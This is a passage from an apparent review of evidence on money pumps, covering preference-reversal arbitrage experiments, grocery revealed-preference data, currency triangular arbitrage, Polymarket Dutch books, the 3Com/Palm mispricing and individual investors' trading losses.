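In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) reduced the experiment to the money pump alone. According to Braga, participants saw one pair of bets at a time, said which bet they preferred and gave "fair" prices for both. If the answers conflicted, the experimenter took them through a round of trades for real money and asked about the same pair again, repeating this until their prices matched their preference. Of 83 participants, 29 reversed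 on the first pair, and they needed an average of 1.7 rounds to stop. Some of them must therefore have lost money more than once on the same pair, so they were exploited repeatedly, though briefly.

Arkes and colleagues report that the total number of preference reversals fell from 39 to 5 when the experimenters allowed at most two rounds of arbitrage, and from 55 to 1 after three rounds when there was no limit.

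Losing money seems to have discouraged further reversals. Before the third and last pair, 40 participants had lost money at least once, and only one of them reversed on that pair. Six of the 43 who had never lost money did. If practice alone had reduced reversals, the people who had already reversed would presumably have been more likely than the others to reverse again.

In *Rationality spillovers*, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) ran the trades for longer. The reversal rate began at 33%, fell by half after three rounds of arbitrage, and was below 5% after the ninth. *Rationality Crossovers* (Cherry and Shogren, 2007) reports a later experiment in which only 2 of 54 participants still reversed their preferences after three rounds.

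These experiments made exploitation easier than it would be elsewhere. The experimenter knew everyone's prices, had an unlimited supply of bets and faced no competitor. More importantly, participants couldn't refuse a trade at the prices they had stated. In both Berg and colleagues and Chu and Chu, a participant who had asked $5 for the long shot had to buy it for $5. In a true money pump, the agent accepts each trade willingly. The student in the recorded interview noticed the problem at the second trade, and he might well have stopped there if real money had been at stake and he had been free to refuse. The losses show what people's answers commit them to, but not how much an exploiter could have taken from people who could refuse.

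### What people learned

Chu and Chu's design makes it hard to tell whether participants became more consistent or only learned to avoid this particular trap. Nobody in their experiment ever played a bet, so, as Braga points out, participants' actual preferences between the bets didn't matter. They could learn to stop losing money just by putting the higher price on whichever bet they said they preferred, without thinking about what either bet was worth.

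There is evidence that participants learned more than how to guard against the experimenter's trades. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reports that Cherry, Crocker and Shogren's participants also reversed less often when they moved on to hypothetical lotteries, including some whose prizes were experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. No one could take their money in these tasks, so guarding against trades would have given them no reason to change their answers.

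But the subjects became consistent mainly by asking less for the long shot. Cherry and Shogren found that arbitrage also tended to lower the prices people later put on other unlikely prizes, even outside preference reversal tasks. This suggests that people learned a fairly specific lesson, to ask less for long shots. It may have been a good lesson, since selling prices for long shots in the 1971 experiment were far above what the bets were worth. It doesn't show that people had learned to be transitive in general. Someone who has stopped overpricing long shots might still choose in a circle among Tversky's five gambles, which involve no pricing.

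People could learn this without losing money. In another version of their experiment, Cherry and Shogren only explained money pumps with hypothetical examples, and the same effects appeared. A conversation had also been enough for most of the people interviewed in 1971.

### Markets without an exploiter

Ordinary buying and selling might teach people to be consistent without anyone exploiting them. James Cox and David Grether tested this in 1996 by having groups of five compete to sell the same bet five times in a row. The person who asked the lowest price sold the bet at the second-lowest price, and the others had to play it. Braga reports that between the first auction and the fifth, the usual reversals fell from 75% to 28% of cases where people had chosen the safer bet. But the opposite reversal, choosing the long shot and pricing the safer bet higher, rose from 8% to 33% of cases where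 people had chosen the long shot.

Imitation could produce much of this. Everyone sees the market price, which is usually below what most of them asked because it is the second-lowest of five. People who move towards it will cut their prices, and they can cut further for the long shot because asking prices for it vary widely. Loomes and colleagues call this shaping. In their experiment, which controlled for it, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank as people gained experience of the market, but preference reversals did not decline.

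In 2009, Jacinto Braga, Steven Humphrey and Chris Starmer found that market experience eliminated the usual reversal and made the opposite one more common. Arkes and colleagues say the three attributed this to an aspect of their procedure. Kim and Hoffman (2018), in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, suggest that watching the long shot lose affects people more when they own it, so they cut its price too far. The opposite reversal is just as exploitable. The arbitrageur sells the person the safer bet, swaps it for the long shot, and buys the long shot back for less than the person paid.

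Kim and Hoffman had some success reducing reversals with a gentler method. They played each bet ten times in front of 42 students before asking any questions, while 35 others answered without a demonstration. Among those who chose the safer bet and priced the two bets differently, 7 of 26 reversed after a demonstration, compared with 9 of 16 without one. The opposite reversal did not become more common. The size of the improvement is uncertain with so few people, but the result suggests that some reversals come from unfamiliarity with the bets.

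Reversals may also be less common with familiar goods. In 1994, Peter Bohm asked 26 Swedish students who wanted to buy a used car to choose between an old Volvo and an old Opel and to bid for both. None of them bid more for the car they had turned down. Bohm compared the reliable Volvo to a safer bet and the more enjoyable Opel to a long shot. Braga finds the comparison unconvincing, because the pleasure of driving an Opel isn't a sum of money that a buyer could focus on when naming a price. The students also had five days to think about a single pair, so they had ample time to make their bids consistent with their choice.

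### A search for money pumps

Arkes and colleagues also looked for people who had been pumped for money through cycles among three or more options. They found 107 articles that mentioned transitivity together with money pumps or Dutch books, but none showed that anyone had been continually exploited in this way. They conclude from this search and the four arbitrage experiments that there is little evidence that inconsistency costs people money, or that people would fail to learn if it did.

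The second half of that conclusion has better support than the first. An article would be evidence that cycles are harmless only if it reported a real attempt to exploit a person with a cycle. The search found no successful attempt in the 107 articles, but it also didn't show that anyone had tried and failed. The same is true of the other 1,032 articles on reversals. As Arkes and colleagues acknowledge, studies without arbitrage generally don't measure what a reversal costs, so the cost could be large or small. People did lose money at first in the four experiments where someone tried to take it.

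Participants stopped losing money under conditions that made learning unusually easy. They could see the loss within minutes of the mistake, and they then faced the same situation again. Loomes and colleagues argue that in ordinary life people meet such open money pumping only in confidence tricks, and that they protect themselves more with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, than with consistent preferences. Braga observes that people get plenty of practice at buying coffee or newspapers but very little at buying a house or choosing a job. Someone with inconsistent preferences about houses might therefore never learn to correct them. But an exploiter would also have trouble profiting from them repeatedly, because few people buy houses often.

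## Grocery shoppers and the money pump index

Supermarket records avoid one weakness of the laboratory trades, where participants couldn't refuse a deal at a price they had named. Shoppers choose their own groceries and pay with their own money, and checkout data can cover the same household for years. But the records show only purchases, so economists have to infer preferences from what people bought and what they could have bought instead.

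### Reading preferences from receipts

If a shopper buys basket A when basket B would have cost no more, economists say she has revealed a preference for A over B, since she could have bought B instead. If B would have cost less, the preference is strict, because she could have bought B and had money left over. Paul Samuelson introduced this approach in 1938.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out preference cycles. If a shopper's purchases reveal a preference for basket A over B, B over C, and so on down to Z, she must never buy Z when A would have been cheaper. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a set of purchases satisfies GARP, some fixed ranking of baskets could have produced it, with the shopper always picking the best one she could afford. No such ranking exists for purchases that violate GARP, assuming that more food is always better than less.

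A violation can involve as few as two baskets. Imagine a shopper who buys only rice and beans:

| | Price of rice | Price of beans | What she buys | Cost | Cost of her other basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $2 | $1 | 4 rice, 1 beans | $9 | $6 |
| Week 2 | $1 | $2 | 1 rice, 4 beans | $9 | $6 |

In week 1 the shopper took the rice basket when she could have had the bean basket and $3 in change, so she seems willing to pay $3 to swap the bean basket for the rice basket. In week 2 she seems willing to pay $3 for the opposite swap. If both were true at once, someone could charge her for each swap in turn, leaving her with the basket she started with and $6 less. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) calls this an "exploitative upgrade service".

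The money pump index is that $6 as a share of the $18 she spent, or 33%. For a longer cycle, each difference is the cost of a purchase minus what the next basket in the cycle would have cost at the same prices. The index is the sum of these differences divided by the total spent on the purchases in the cycle.

An arbitrageur could also collect the $6 by buying the bean basket in week 1 and the rice basket in week 2, when each costs $6, and selling the shopper whichever one she wants at that week's shelf prices. The arbitrageur would need a rice basket in stock at the start and would have one again at the end. But the shopper would pay $18 for the two baskets, the same as at the supermarket, so the arbitrageur would only be diverting from the shop $6 that she was already overpaying.

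### What 494 households could have lost

Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed the money pump index in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (2011) and calculated it for 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern US city between June 1991 and June 1993. The data covered products such as cereal, coffee, eggs, butter and ice cream. They combined purchases into 26 four-week periods so that a household that stocked up one week and bought nothing the next wouldn't look inconsistent.

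Of the 494 households, 396 violated GARP at least once. All but one of these had at least one pair of periods in which their choices contradicted each other, like the shopper with the rice and beans. The data therefore mostly show people reversing their choice between two baskets, and provide much less evidence about cycles among three or more. The contradictions were infrequent, averaging about three of the 325 possible pairs of periods.

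The index averaged about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 for a household spending the average $213 a month. The 6% applies only to the periods that form a cycle, not to every month. At the average rate, a household with three separate contradictory pairs, covering six of the 26 periods, could have lost about $77 over two years, or 1.4% of what it spent.

Echenique and colleagues' figure is a possible loss that nobody actually collected. They write that "the devious arbitrager is a fictional character", and they take no position on whether real arbitragers would drive inconsistent consumers out of the market. To collect the money, someone would have had to predict a household's purchases, store the butter and ice cream until the right month, and persuade the household to buy from them at supermarket prices. This would have earned them about $77 in two years, before the cost of freezer storage.

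### Coupons, old prices and changing tastes

Even the possible loss may come partly from errors in the data. About 14% of purchases weren't at the shelf price, mostly because people used coupons, and the records showed a coupon only when someone used it. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices, then asked how large a money pump the resulting price errors could produce for a household whose choices were consistent. To do this, they had to assume that an extra dollar was worth the same to the household in every period.

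In the rice and beans example, the two baskets differ by three units of each food. If the recorded prices contain random errors with a standard deviation of *s* per unit, the measured money pump has a standard deviation of 6*s*. A $6 pump would then be significant at the usual 5% level only if *s* were below about 61 cents. With larger errors, a consistent shopper could too easily have produced the same figures.

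Echenique and colleagues estimated the size of the errors from the spread of coupon discounts. With errors of that size, none of the violations in their data was significant. About 5% of the violations became significant only when they reduced the assumed errors to a fifth of that size. The 6% might therefore come entirely from coupons. This doesn't prove that the households were consistent, because the test rejects consistency less often than its nominal 5% level implies and could miss real contradictions.

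Tastes may also have changed. A household that wants more ice cream in summer might follow one ranking in July and another in January, and so violate GARP even though its choices are consistent within each season. To check this, Echenique and colleagues grouped purchases into ice cream and all other food. They found no seasonal pattern: the index was 1.52% between summer and winter, compared with 2.16% between winter and spring. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, did find a seasonal effect among 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. Combining a customer's spring purchases of meat and vegetables with their autumn or winter ones produced slightly more inconsistency than combining random selections of months.

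Shoppers may also have been paying little attention to prices. Suppose the prices of rice and beans swap every week, and a shopper assumes last week's prices still apply. She buys plenty of rice in week 1 and plenty of beans in week 2, each time mistakenly thinking she is choosing the cheaper food. She would overpay by $6 even if her preferences were transitive. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) shows that a model of this kind, in which consumers choose sensibly but misperceive prices, can recover what people want from inconsistent purchases.

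Seror (2024), in *Semi-Parametric Approach to Behavioral Biases*, applied a related idea to the households that Echenique and colleagues studied. Seror adjusted each household's purchases for either inattention or a tendency to focus on whatever stands out, and this explained more than 99% of the violations. The method picks the strength of the bias that makes the adjusted choices as consistent as possible, so a good fit is weaker evidence than it seems. Seror did check that the adjustment hadn't simply made GARP harder to violate. The result makes it plausible that many of these households had no preference cycle, in which case a shop could remove the apparent money pump by displaying its prices more clearly.

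### Averages and totals

Most households with any violations have several, and there is more than one sensible way to combine them. Kader gives an example of a consumer whose purchases over three periods contain three cycles:

| Periods in the cycle | Total spent | Could be extracted | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | $20 | $5 | 25% |
| 2 and 3 | $24 | $3 | 12.5% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | $35 | $7 | 20% |

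The average index is 19.2%. The average is easy to calculate with three periods, but with 26 there are about 4 × 10²⁵ potential cycles to check, so Echenique and colleagues looked only at cycles of up to four periods. In a comment on their paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2013) showed that calculating the exact mean or median is computationally hard, which makes it impractical for large datasets. They proposed reporting each household's largest and smallest index instead, which can be computed quickly.

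Kader estimates the mean by sampling. The method shuffles the periods into a random order, checks all the pairs and the cycles formed by neighbouring periods in that order, and repeats this about 1,200 times for a typical household. Short cycles appear more often than long ones, so they get less weight. For the 396 inconsistent households, the mean was 6.07%, compared with 6.10% from short cycles alone, so the original shortcut had made almost no difference. The smallest index averaged 3.4% and the largest 9.4%. The 6% figure is a reliable summary of the recorded purchases, whatever their cause.

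Lanier and colleagues measure the most an arbitrageur could extract in total, which none of these figures does. They call this amount the total money pump. In Kader's example, it is $7. The three amounts add up to $15, but nobody could take that much because the cycles share purchases and the consumer buys each basket only once. Lanier and colleagues imagine an arbitrageur who supplies everything the consumer buys and acquires the same baskets in the cheapest possible order. They prove that the arbitrageur's profit equals the least the consumer could be overpaying, whatever the consumer's tastes, to get the same total satisfaction over the whole period.

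They also prove that if prices and purchases keep following the same overall pattern, an arbitrageur who knows only how often each price and each basket comes up can earn as much per period in the long run as one who foresees every purchase. This makes exploitation easier in theory, but the theorem does not cover storage or shoppers who change their habits.

However, the total money pump can be positive for someone whose preferences are consistent. Suppose a shopper buys one tub of ice cream in winter, when it costs $1, and two tubs in summer, when it costs $2. She spends $5. An arbitrageur who bought two tubs in winter and one in summer would spend $4 and could sell her the same tubs for $5, making $1. Yet she has not violated GARP, since two tubs in winter would have cost more than she spent that season. She wanted more ice cream in summer, and the arbitrageur profited by storing a tub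 bought at the winter price.

Dean and Martin (2011), in *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data*, measure something else again: the cheapest way to make a shopper's record consistent by ignoring some of the preferences it reveals. Ignoring a preference costs the difference in price between the basket the shopper bought and the one she passed up. For the shopper with the rice and beans, it is enough to ignore one of her two preferences, at a cost of $3. This table compares the main measures for her two weeks of shopping:

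| Measure | What it calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Money pump index | Money extractable from a cycle, as a share of spending in that cycle | 33% |
| Total money pump | The most that anyone could extract from the whole record | $6 |
| Afriat's index | How far every budget must shrink before the contradiction disappears | 33% |
| Minimum cost | Cost of the preferences to ignore, as a share of all spending | 17% |
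| Houtman–Maks index | Largest share of purchases that are consistent with each other | 50% |

Dean and Martin's measure gives much smaller numbers for long records. If the same shopper had another 22 weeks of consistent $9 purchases, her money pump index would still be 33%, but her minimum cost would fall to $3 out of $216, or 1.4%. Dean and Martin studied 977 households in Denver over 24 months and found an average of 0.16% of total spending, with 2.68% for the least consistent household. About 31% of the households had no violations. The gap between the 0.16% in Denver and the 6% in the Midwest comes largely from what each measure divides by, so it doesn't mean that Denver shoppers were nearly forty times as consistent.

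### Compared with random shopping

A small possible loss might mean that shoppers are consistent or that groceries offer few opportunities to lose money. To distinguish between these explanations, Dean and Martin simulated shoppers who faced the same prices and budgets but chose at random. The simulated shoppers had an average minimum cost of 0.45%, so even random shoppers would have lost very little by this measure. Real households did better, at roughly a third of that figure, and the typical household was at least as consistent as 73% of its simulated counterparts.

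Chen and colleagues found a similar gap using the money pump index. Their real shoppers averaged 5.6% on meat and vegetables, and simulated ones averaged 12.5%. Only 23% of the real shoppers had records that were distinguishable from random choice at the 5% level.

These comparisons depend heavily on how finely the researchers divide up the groceries. Dean and Martin's main analysis has three categories: drinks, meals and snacks. When they used 38 categories instead, the figure for real households barely changed, at 0.18%, but the figure for random shoppers fell to 0.01%, making them the more consistent group. Echenique and colleagues tracked individual brands and also found that random shoppers were more consistent. On average, three or four of 494 random shoppers violated GARP, compared with 396 real households.

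This is because a random shopper spreads spending over every product, so one month's basket looks much like another's. Real households bought from only about eight of the 38 categories in a month. When Dean and Martin made their random shoppers imitate the way real households divide their budgets, the real households were again more consistent. This comparison seems fairer, and it suggests that households are moderately consistent in a setting where inconsistency costs little money.

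### Whether inconsistent people do worse

People who regularly lose money through inconsistent choices might end up poorer. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) looked for such a link among 1,182 Dutch adults. Each participant made 25 decisions online, dividing points between two accounts at varying exchange rates. The computer then picked one account at random and paid out the points in it. This has the same structure as shopping for two goods, so the researchers could check the choices against GARP. They scored each person by how far every budget would have to shrink to remove the contradictions.

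People who were younger, had higher incomes or had more education were more consistent. Among those who managed their household's finances, consistency one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, after controlling for income, education, occupation and family structure. The link hardly changed when the researchers added further controls. They interpret it as evidence that people differ in a general ability to make good decisions, which affects both their answers in the experiment and their wealth.

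Losses like the grocery ones above can't explain such a large difference, because saving 1.4% of a food bill would not make a household 15% richer. More likely, people who are careful with an unfamiliar money problem are also careful with mortgages and pensions. Some of the less consistent households may have lost money to people who noticed their mistakes, but the study could not detect this.

Chen and colleagues tested whether there is such a general ability by giving a similar task to the 1,055 customers whose supermarket records they had. They found almost no correlation (−0.006) between a person's money pump index in the experiment and in the supermarket, and three other measures of consistency gave similar results. In a separate group of 302 customers, people who were consistent when dividing money between risky accounts also tended to be consistent when dividing it with a stranger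 (a correlation of about 0.4) or between ham and tomatoes (about 0.3). So answering this kind of question does seem to involve some skill, but that skill doesn't carry over to grocery shopping.

Consistency in the supermarket also persisted little over time. Among 938 customers with four years of records, the correlation between consistency in one pair of years and in the other was between 0.11 and 0.19, depending on how the years were paired. Knowing who shopped inconsistently in 2018 and 2019 would therefore be little help to a would-be exploiter looking for inconsistent shoppers in 2020 and 2021. Noise in the measure may partly explain these low correlations, and it would also lower the correlation with the experiment.

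The link with income is also fragile in grocery data. Echenique and colleagues found a higher index among poorer, older and less educated households. Dean and Martin also found an association with income, but it disappeared once they adjusted for how easily each household's prices and budgets could reveal contradictions. In Chen and colleagues' data, neither income nor education predicted consistency in the supermarket. People who shopped on more days each month were more consistent, which might reflect practice.

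In another experiment, reported in *Inconsistency Pays?*, Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2010) gave 881 Canadians 40 choices between smaller payments sooner and larger payments later, and 32 choices between gambles. Most participants were inconsistent about time, for example by demanding different compensation for the same wait depending on when it began. Most also made choices between gambles that no expected utility maximiser would make. Both groups had higher expected earnings than the consistent participants, even after the researchers controlled for risk-taking and socioeconomic background.

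The main explanation is that the consistent participants were consistently impatient or consistently cautious. Someone who always takes the smaller, earlier payment is consistent but earns less than someone who waits half the time. The impatient person may still be getting what they want, since the experiment measured only how much money people earned, and they might reasonably prefer a smaller amount sooner. These inconsistencies also aren't preference cycles, and nobody was trading against the participants. If an arbitrageur had traded with them, the people who changed their minds about waiting might have earned less.

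## Price cycles in currency and prediction markets

Banks and trading firms look for inconsistent prices and trade against them, whereas the arbitrageur who could have profited from inconsistent grocery shoppers was hypothetical. Researchers can measure how often market prices form a cycle, how long it lasts, and sometimes how much money traders make from it. Because markets publish their prices, researchers don't have to infer preferences from receipts, as they do for the money pump index.

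Prices can form a cycle even when no trader's preferences do. Imagine three banks that each deal in one pair of currencies. The first sells euros for $1.25, the second buys euros for ¥125.075, and the third sells dollars for ¥100. A trader with $1 million can go round all three:

| Trade | Trader gives | Trader receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | €800,000 |
| 2 | €800,000 | ¥100,060,000 |
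| 3 | ¥100,060,000 | $1,000,600 |

This is triangular arbitrage. The trader is $600 richer and holds dollars again, so they can repeat the trades until one of the banks changes its rate. The second bank could have bought euros for ¥125 through the other two, so it overpaid by ¥60,000, which equals the trader's $600 profit. It may have been slow to update its rate. The cycle exists only in the banks' combined rates and not in any one bank's preferences, much as different majorities of a group can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X when no member has all three preferences.

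The profit vanishes if each trade costs 0.02% of the amount traded, or about $200. Banks normally charge slightly more for a currency than they pay for it, so trading through all three currencies and back to the first usually loses money.

### How long currency gaps last

Aiba, Hatano and colleagues, in *Triangular arbitrage as an interaction among foreign exchange rates*, found these gaps among the dollar, euro and yen for around 90 minutes a day in 1999. But they used indicative quotes, which banks publish as a guide without promising to trade at them, so the gaps may have been harder to exploit than this early research suggested.

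Fenn, Howison and colleagues (2008), in *The Mirage of Triangular Arbitrage in the Spot Foreign Exchange Market*, used second-by-second prices at which a trader could actually have dealt, covering four weeks in October 2005. They found 10,018 gaps among the dollar, euro and Swiss franc. About 60% lasted a second or less, and 95% lasted five seconds or less. About 94% were worth less than one basis point, which is a hundredth of a percent, or $100 on a $1 million trade. Only seven were larger than the six-basis-point gap in the invented example above.

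Capturing these small profits is risky because all three trades have to go through. If one bank changes its rate first, the trader is left with a currency they don't want, and getting rid of it costs about 1.5 basis points. In trades involving the yen, a completed round earned less than half a basis point on average. Fenn and colleagues calculated that a trader would therefore have needed to complete about 80% of attempts to break even, which they thought unrealistic with so many competitors. A trader who never failed could have made just under €400,000 in the four weeks by staking €1 million more than 17,000 times, but fees would have taken about €100,000 of that.

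Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2020) studied prices from 1999 to 2010 on EBS, an electronic currency trading platform, in *Execution Risk and Arbitrage Opportunities in the Foreign Exchange Markets*. They couldn't see who traded, so they judged from the next second's prices whether an arbitrageur's orders would have succeeded. By this estimate, triangular arbitrage was generally profitable before the mid-2000s, even allowing for failed trades. After the platform let many more banks connect their computers directly, arbitrageurs could expect to lose money unless they were faster than most of their rivals.

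An earlier paper by the same team, *Free Lunch! Arbitrage Opportunities in the Foreign Exchange Markets* (2012), reported that the chance of a gap disappearing within one second rose from less than 50% in 1999 to about 90% in 2009. Gaps also became rarer. *Has Automated Trading Promoted Efficiency in the FX Spot Market?* (Schaumburg, 2014) found dollar–euro–yen gaps of more than a quarter of a basis point in more than 5% of seconds in the early 2000s, and in almost none between 2008 and 2013.

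Researchers disagree about whether exploitation caused the decline in currency price cycles. Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2014), in *Rise of the Machines*, linked the decline mainly to computers accepting prices that others had posted, which is what an arbitrageur does. Mahmoodzadeh and Tseng (2019), in *Spot Arbitrage in FX Market and Algorithmic Trading*, instead credit the computers that post prices, and argue that competition among these computers also creates some cycles. If they are right, we can infer little from the decline about how often anyone lost money, because a bank that corrects its rate before anyone trades on it has lost nothing. Banks may still correct their rates so quickly because of the threat of exploitation.

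### Dutch books on Polymarket

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a particular event happens, sometimes produce Dutch books, or sets of bets with a guaranteed loss. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election:

| Contract | Price | If Ann wins | If Bob wins | If Cat wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann wins | 50¢ | $1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob wins | 30¢ | 0 | $1 | 0 |
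| Cat wins | 15¢ | 0 | 0 | $1 |
| All three | 95¢ | $1 | $1 | $1 |

Someone who buys all three contracts makes 5 cents whoever wins. If the prices were 50, 35 and 21 cents, they would add up to $1.06, and a trader could profit by buying a "no" contract on each candidate. These contracts would cost 50, 65 and 79 cents, or $1.94 in total, and two of them would pay $1 each.

Anyone who sold all three contracts for 95 cents would be certain to lose 5 cents. But the contracts may come from three different sellers, one who gives Ann a 45% chance, one who gives Bob 25%, and one who gives Cat 10%. Each seller expects to make money and can have consistent beliefs about the election, even though the three together lose 5 cents.

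In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) looked for profits of this kind on Polymarket, a large prediction market that records its trades on a public blockchain. They examined 86 million bids in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025, a period that included the US presidential election. They grouped each account's trades made within about an hour, then checked whether the account had acquired a complete set of outcomes at a combined price that guaranteed a profit.

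They estimated that traders made $39.6 million in this way. About $29 million came from markets with several outcomes, like the election above, and $10.6 million from trading "yes" and "no" on a single outcome. They also had a language model search for logically linked markets, such as one on an election's winner and another on the winning margin. They checked its answers by hand and were left with 13 pairs, from which traders had made only about $95,000. The most successful account made $2.0 million from 4,049 transactions. The top ten accounts together made about $8.2 million, a fifth of the total.

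Traders probably took risks to make much of the $39.6 million. Someone who buys "yes" for 40 cents and "no" for 50 cents half an hour later makes 10 cents, but could have lost money if the odds had moved the other way. The method also let traders leave unlikely outcomes out of a set, even though one of them could still happen.

Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, applied much stricter criteria to the same twelve months and found only $291,424 in profit. They left out trades in a single outcome because "yes" and "no" share one order book, which makes it hard to buy both at once for less than $1. In other markets, they counted trades only if the trader completed the set within ten minutes and waited for the result, or used a conversion that Polymarket offers within about ten seconds of buying the contracts. Their figure is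 the better estimate of riskless profit, though it excludes traders who assembled a set more slowly.

Someone who holds "no" on both Ann and Bob will get $1 if either of them wins and $2 if Cat wins. Polymarket therefore lets them convert the two contracts into $1 in cash and a "yes" on Cat before the election. It offers no conversion in the opposite direction. In order books from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 36 gaps that traders could have exploited by converting contracts, and 2,098 in the opposite direction. On an earlier version of Polymarket, which had no conversion at all, gaps were about equally common in both directions.

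This suggests that traders are much more willing to close a gap when they get their money back immediately. A Dutch book is a weak money pump when the exploiter can't use the money until the result is known, and conversion brings it closer to a strong one. Conversions produced 97% of the $1.12 million in profits that Gebele and colleagues identified across all the periods they studied. The typical profit per conversion fell as more traders took part, from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to 8 cents by early 2026.

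*Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) examined 75 million snapshots of the prices on offer for 173 basketball games. It found seven usable price gaps within single markets, which lasted a median of 3.6 seconds. Each round of snapshots took between 3.6 and 5.5 seconds, so the study would have missed many shorter gaps and could time the others only roughly.

They found another 290 gaps between markets on who would win a game and markets on the margin. If a bet on one team to win costs 60 cents, and a bet that the other team won't lose by more than one point costs 39 cents, buying both costs 99 cents and pays at least $1. The median return was about 1%, but in roughly three-quarters of cases a trader could buy only 15 pairs on average at those prices, for a profit of perhaps 15 cents.

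### 3Com and Palm

Large, obvious price gaps can last for months if traders can't act on them. On 2 March 2000, the computer networking company 3Com sold 5% of its subsidiary Palm, which made hand-held computers, to the public. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders later that year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share should therefore have been worth at least as much as 1.5 Palm shares.

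At the end of Palm's first day of trading, its shares cost $95.06 and 3Com shares cost $81.81. Lamont and Thaler (2003) calculate in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* that the Palm shares attached to one 3Com share were worth $145. This gave the rest of 3Com an implied value of minus $63 a share, although it was profitable and held more than $10 a share in cash and securities. Newspapers discussed the discrepancy the next day, but the implied value stayed negative for 47 trading days.

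To profit from this, an arbitrageur would buy 3Com and sell Palm short, which means borrowing Palm shares, selling them, and returning the same number later. But few Palm shares were available to borrow. 3Com still held most of them, and the brokerage firms and institutions that controlled much of the rest had generally agreed not to lend them straight away. Two weeks later, option prices implied that betting against Palm until November would cost 29% of the share price. When Lamont and Thaler valued Palm using six-month option prices instead of its share price, the implied value of the rest of 3Com was $1.56 a share instead of minus $16.26, so most of the apparent profit disappeared.

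The gap narrowed as short sellers managed to borrow more shares, and it closed when 3Com announced that the tax authorities had approved its plan. People who bought Palm at the end of the first day had lost 61% by the day before 3Com handed out its Palm shares, while people who bought 3Com had lost 17%. Buying Palm directly was close to a dominated choice, since the same money spent on 3Com would have brought more Palm shares unless 3Com cancelled the plan. Many buyers may not have known about the cheaper route, which would explain their choice without a preference cycle.

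### How a market differs from one cyclic agent

When a price inconsistency is public and traders can trade on it and get their money back soon afterwards, they usually exploit it quickly, which tends to remove it. Currency gaps met all three conditions and mostly lasted seconds. On Polymarket, gaps were far more common where traders had to wait for their money. The Palm gap lasted for months because traders could hardly trade on it at all.

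Someone with a preference cycle is harder to find than a gap between currency prices, because nobody publishes people's preferences. But they might be more profitable once found. When a trader buys euros from the first bank, they use up the euros it will sell at $1.25, and its price rises. Selling someone A in exchange for B and a dollar doesn't directly change their preference for C over A, so the exploiter could keep going until the person learned, refused or ran out of money.

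Arbitrage in markets also doesn't always exploit the same party. One gap may come from a slow bank in London and the next from a different bank in Tokyo, so thousands of profitable trades may exploit many different parties once each. The market can become more consistent when a slow bank buys better software or stops trading, without anyone's preferences changing. The disappearance of currency gaps is therefore weak evidence that a person or an AI system would adopt transitive preferences after losing money.

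Arbitrageurs in these markets also compete with each other, which helps explain why conversions on Polymarket now earn only a few cents each. A lone seller who discovered someone's preference cycle could keep charging the full price for every swap.

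## Investors and customers who lose money repeatedly

Investors and customers lose far more money than experimenters have taken from people with inconsistent preferences in the laboratory. Many lose it year after year, often to the same kinds of firm. Finance and retailing are therefore promising places to look for money pumps, although false beliefs, inattention, impatience and a taste for gambling can also cause repeated losses.

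### Stock traders

*Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2009) uses the complete trading history of every investor in Taiwan. Trading cut the annual return on individuals' combined portfolio by 3.8 percentage points, or $380 a year on $10,000 of shares. The losses were equivalent to 2.2% of Taiwan's GDP. Financial institutions gained 1.5 percentage points a year from trading, and half of their profits went to foreign institutions, according to UC Davis' *Individuals Lose Playing the Market*.

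Virtually all of the individuals' trading losses came from aggressive orders, which are priced to go through quickly. The person or firm on the other side of the trade was willing to wait and may know more about what the share is worth.

An investor who buys a share, sells it for less and later buys it back at the original price has the same share and less money, like someone caught in a money pump. But the price changed between trades, and the investor's expectations probably changed with it. As with casino gamblers, poor forecasts or enjoyment could also explain the trades. Trading records can't distinguish these explanations from a preference cycle, because they don't show how anyone ranked three options at the same moment.

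False beliefs alone can produce a money pump. *Extrapolators Beware the Money Pump* (2026), a note from the investment firm Elm Wealth, describes a hypothetical Mr. X who decides how much to invest in a risky asset by assuming that its return over the past year will continue. Two astute traders, Ms. Ping and Mr. Pong, want to take his money. For illustration, suppose the price rises to $120, and Mr. X expects it to keep rising, so he buys a share from them. The price then falls to $90, he expects it to keep falling, and he sells the share back. He agreed to both trades, and he now has the same number of shares as before and $30 less. Ping and Pong can repeat this for as long as he keeps extrapolating and they can keep moving the price. Yet Mr. X has no preference cycle. He always prefers whichever he thinks will be worth more, the share or the cash, and his trades reverse because that belief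 changes.

### Paying more for the same thing

Funds that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, hold almost identical shares, so an investor should normally choose the one with the lowest fees. Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2010), in *Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?*, had people divide $10,000 among four such funds and rewarded them according to how their portfolios performed. Participants couldn't use the funds' advice or other services, which might otherwise have justified a higher fee, but they still overwhelmingly failed to minimise fees. Each extra percentage point in fees would cost about $100 a year on $10,000.

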